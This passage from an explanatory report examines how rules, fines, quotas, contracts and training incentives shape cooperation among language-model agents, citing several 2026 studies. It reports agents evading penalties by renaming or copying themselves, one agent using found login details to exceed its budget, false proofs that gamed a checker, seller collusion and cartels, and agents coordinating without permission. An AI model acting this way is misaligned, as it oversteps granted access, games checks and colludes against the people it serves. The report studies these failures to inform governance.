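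In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested some of these conditions on laboratory groups that drew on a common pool. They report that talking helped, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that could fine one another but not talk were no better off after paying for the fines. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines came closest to the best possible result.

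These findings are about people, so we can apply them to agents only by analogy. The analogy is weakest where it depends on members staying the same. An agent that can start four copies of itself has five votes on the rules. An agent that can change its name can leave its record behind, and one that restarts without its memory can't learn from earlier penalties.

Suppose an agent gains 6 units by breaking a rule, the first offence brings only a warning, and later offences bring a heavy fine. An agent that takes a new name after every warning gains 6 units each time and avoids the fine. Charging more than 6 units for a new name would remove the gain, but honest newcomers would also have to pay.

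An operator that runs every agent can prevent this by having the harness assign permanent names. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from two harder ones. When several organisations put agents into a shared marketplace, they have to agree on rules that none of them can enforce alone. On the open internet, agents have no common authority. The report, which the Australian government commissioned, includes standards for identifying agents in its list of what is missing.

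### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making it in an agent's interest to cooperate. Six models played four small games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and the prompt told each agent to maximise its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

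**Repetition** lets agents respond to defection by withholding future cooperation. With an 80% chance of another round each time, two agents that always cooperate can expect 10 points each. An agent that defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round if its partner stops cooperating, for an expected total of 7.

**Reputation** works as in the donor game. Partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent record.

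**A mediator** is a program that plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. It can cooperate when both agents use it and defect when only one does. Two agents that use it get 2 points each, while an agent that defects against the mediator instead of using it gets only 1.

**A contract** requires players to transfer points depending on their moves. If each player must give the other 2 points for defecting, an agent that defects against a cooperator ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

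The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation each method achieved. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| | Models in equal numbers | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record | 32% | – |
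| Reputation, also showing the records of earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection increased cooperation when a mechanism was in place and reduced it otherwise. The selection pressure that spread exploitative strategies in Willis and colleagues' simulation can therefore favour cooperation if the rules make it profitable.

Reputation was surprisingly poor at encouraging cooperation. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Showing them a shorter history tended to help, so operators shouldn't assume that a longer record is better.

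Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, so a group can cooperate well under a contract while one member does poorly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

These tests used language-model agents, but only in tiny games, with three repetitions of each combination of players. The program recorded every move and enforced every contract perfectly. In a coding team, somebody would have to determine whether an agent had done the work it promised. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the same tools can also serve a cartel. For example, three sellers could sign a contract requiring anyone who undercuts the others to compensate them.

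### Quotas on a shared budget

A quota makes it impossible for an agent to take more than a set amount, rather than just less profitable. In GovSim's lake, a quota of 10 tons a month for each of five agents would preserve the fish. But if one agent starts a copy that gets its own quota, the six can catch enough to wipe out the fish. The quota therefore has to apply to whoever controls the agents, not to each copy.

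Fixed quotas can also waste resources. If ten agents each get 100,000 tokens, one that needs 150,000 will fail even if the others leave half of theirs unused. The operator could return unused tokens to a shared pool, but agents would then have a reason to exaggerate what they need.

The evidence on quotas is indirect and comes from simulation. Rehm's agents could pass laws limiting their catches, and groups with law-making powers starved less often. But these groups could pass other laws too, so the experiment doesn't show how much the catch limits reduced starvation. A quota also needs technical enforcement. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the agent that found its own model's login details could make requests outside its $500 budget.

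### How large a fine has to be

In the public goods game with five agents and 10 units each, an agent that holds back gains 6 units. If a rule imposes a fine *F* and catches the agent with probability *p*, the fine deters an agent that cares only about its average payoff when

$$pF > 6$$

A fine of 10 units therefore works only if the chance of detection is above 60%.

| Fine | Detection has to exceed |
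|---|---|
| 6 | 100%, so the fine never deters |
| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 30% |

Fining honest contributors by mistake weakens deterrence. If this happens with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 6, because an agent can't avoid every fine by contributing. With a fine of 10, a 70% chance of catching an offender and a 15% chance of fining an honest agent, holding back adds only 5.5 units to the expected fine, less than the 6 units the agent gains by doing so.

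Raising the fine can make up for poor detection, but only up to what an agent can pay. An agent that holds back while the other four contribute ends the round with 26 units, so a fine of 60 deters it no more than a fine of 26. Larger fines also do more harm when imposed on the wrong agent.

### When agents have to punish one another

Sanctions also require members to carry them out. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, members of the club with sanctions got 20 extra tokens each round to reward or punish others. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. In a club of all seven agents, a member that contributed nothing gained about 15 tokens by holding back its 20. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18. But each of the six would do better by leaving the punishment to the others, so punishing is itself a contribution to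 a public good.

The agents rarely punished. Those running Llama-3.3-70B handed out 0.06 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 for people in the human experiment. The Llama agents still chose this club more than 99% of the time and contributed generously. But a reward takes one token from the giver and gives the recipient only one, so agents that all reward one another equally gain nothing. The Llama agents may have contributed because of the rewards, or they may have preferred this club and contributed anyway.

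Agents can also punish the wrong members. In a public goods game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, and allowing punishment didn't increase cooperation at any model size tested.

Revenge, which sometimes leads people to punish cooperators, doesn't explain this result. The punishments an agent gave in one round had almost no relation to those it had received in the round before, and some models already punished high contributors in the first round. The name given to the punishment didn't explain the pattern either. A program that fines agents according to their recorded contributions would at least fine the right ones.

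### Published rules in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a program of this kind on two agents acting as sellers. Each agent decided how much of two products to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. Sellers in such a market can collude by each making only one product and leaving the other to their rival.

The researchers compared three versions of the market: one with no rules against collusion, one with a written ban in the prompt, and one with public rules that a program enforced. The program looked for signs of collusion in the sellers' output and gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Sellers that changed their behaviour could return to good standing, and they received a notice of their current status each round.

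Their condition for deterrence has the same form as the one above:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for a round and *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty. *S* is the expected cost of that penalty, which includes the profits a seller loses while suspended.

With enforcement, severe collusion fell from 45 of 90 runs (50%) to 5 of 90 (5.6%). The average level of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, so some collusion remained. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

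This is the most direct test of graduated sanctions on language-model agents, though it used small models from 2025 and only two sellers at a time. The researchers scored collusion by how far each seller specialised and how unevenly the two shared the market for each product. The enforcement program penalised much the same pattern, so a seller could lower its collusion score by making a little more of the other product, even if customers paid almost as much as before. Comparing prices would show whether customers benefited.

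### DeepMind's proposals and the power to punish

Google DeepMind's researchers drew on Ostrom's work after false proofs spread through their group of mathematical agents. According to The Next Web, they treat the shared library of proofs as a commons that needs its own rules. The Indian Express reports that they recommend open channels that people can audit, graduated sanctions and a way for agents to make collective decisions. Clark adds that they want a way to resolve disputes.

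The deterrence condition helps explain why their warning failed. An agent kept all its existing credit when a false proof was rejected. If a successful false proof earns one credit and a rejected one loses *k*, cheating gains credit on average whenever the chance of detection is below 1/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 0, cheating gains credit on average unless detection is certain. Taking away four credits for each rejected proof would lower the threshold to 20%. In the run, agents could see that the chance of detection was close to zero, so a harsher threat alone would have done little to deter them.

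DeepMind hasn't tested these proposals on agents. The case for them rests on the analogy with people and on what one kind of group seemed to lack. Simpler changes might have worked better. The researchers argue that repairing the checker leads to an endless contest with cheaters, but repairing it would have stopped this trick. Leaving solved problems open to everyone would also have removed the pressure to cheat before the problems ran out.

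Agents can misuse the power to punish. Suppose five agents set fines by majority vote, and those who vote for a fine split the proceeds. Three of them can fine the other two 10 units each and gain about 6.7 units apiece, more than they could gain by holding back their contributions. Sending the fines to the operator removes this profit. But in a contest like DeepMind's, agents would still have a reason to suspend an honest rival.

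Requiring four votes out of five would protect honest agents better, but two cheaters could then block any penalty by voting together. If the agents are copies of one model and tend to vote the same way, wrongful penalties and blocked penalties both become more likely. An outside judge avoids these voting blocs but gives whoever controls the judge control over the group.

### Five towns with the same rules

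*EMERGENCE WORLD* is Emergence AI's own account of an experiment in which agents governed themselves for up to about two weeks. The company set up five simulated towns with ten agents each. Each of four towns used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Every town's rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for some of these, including arson. The agents needed energy to survive and could pass proposals with 70% approval.

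| Town | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents were alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All the agents died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| Mixed models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising after 15 days |

The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 46 crimes a day, so the Gemini town's much higher total is misleading. Crime in the mixed-model town levelled off when seven of its ten agents died. Emergence AI suggests, based on this levelling off, that mixing models may have limited the disorder, but it isn't a sign that the survivors had established order.

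The GPT-5-mini town shows that obeying rules isn't enough to keep a group going. Its agents committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive. In the Claude town, 98% of the 332 votes were in favour. The company worries that the agents were approving proposals automatically, but they may have proposed only things that nearly everyone wanted.

Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the all-Claude town. Emergence AI suggests that they picked up bad norms from the other agents. They might instead have been retaliating, or competing for energy that others had taken. Testing Claude agents under the same shortages, but without the other models, would help separate these explanations.

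The figures come from one run of each town, though the company says it ran each several times with broadly similar results. It also says it isn't making causal claims about the models. Because the company didn't vary the rules, the experiment can't show whether the ban on crime or the 70% threshold helped. The experiment does suggest that the same rules can produce very different results with different models.

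### What training rewards

Developers can also change an agent's incentives before it joins a group by choosing which behaviour to reward in training. Anderson argues that each way of training agents together risks a different failure. In a made-up example, two agents work side by side and each can take one of four actions. The table shows how much each action changes the agent's reward under three scoring methods.

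| Action | Team's total output | Output credited to the agent | Agent's credited output minus its partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up 2 points to help the partner gain 5 | +3 | −2 | −7 |
| Give up 2 points to make the partner lose 5 | −7 | −2 | +3 |
| Take credit for 5 points of the partner's work | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Join a cheat that adds 5 points to each agent's score | +10 | +5 | 0 |

Rewarding agents for their team's total score encourages them to help each other, but also to join in cheating. Anderson worries that agents trained this way will abandon their own task for one the group gives them. He reports that OpenAI believes its training had this effect when it taught agents to work under an orchestrator, which seems to have made them defer to other agents more generally.

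Training can instead reward agents for how much they appear to have contributed relative to the others. This gives them a reason to claim credit for others' work or to hide their own so that nobody else can claim credit for it. They may also free-ride if the scorer can't tell who did the work.

Competitive training rewards an agent for outperforming its rivals, which can encourage it to sabotage them or try to gain power over them. In the example, two agents trained this way have no reason to cheat together, but with three agents, two could still gain by cooperating against the third. Anderson cites Claude's cartels in Vending-Bench Arena as a case of this.

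Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on groups of agents, said in interviews reported by the newsletter Understanding AI that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He described this cooperation as very difficult to train. OpenAI had taught its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents distracted them.

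This makes it less surprising that OpenAI's agents organised themselves readily in July, but it doesn't show that shared objectives caused the attack. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and Anderson doesn't know whether they had similar training. His account of the three kinds of training rests on reasoning about incentives and on a few incidents. To test it, a developer could train copies of one model under each kind of reward and give them the same group task.

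Combining the rewards solves only part of the problem. Suppose an agent's reward is its own score plus a fraction *w* of its partner's. The agent loses 2 points by helping and its partner gains 5, so helping raises the agent's reward when *w* is above 0.4, while sabotage never does. But the joint cheat raises both scores, so any such reward also encourages cheating. To discourage it, the developer has to stop counting points gained by cheating.

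Training almost ended joint rule-breaking among Luo and colleagues' reviewing agents, an encouraging small-scale result. But the researchers already knew which rule the agents were breaking and could check whether they followed it. Rewarding honest work is harder when nobody knows in advance how a group will cheat.
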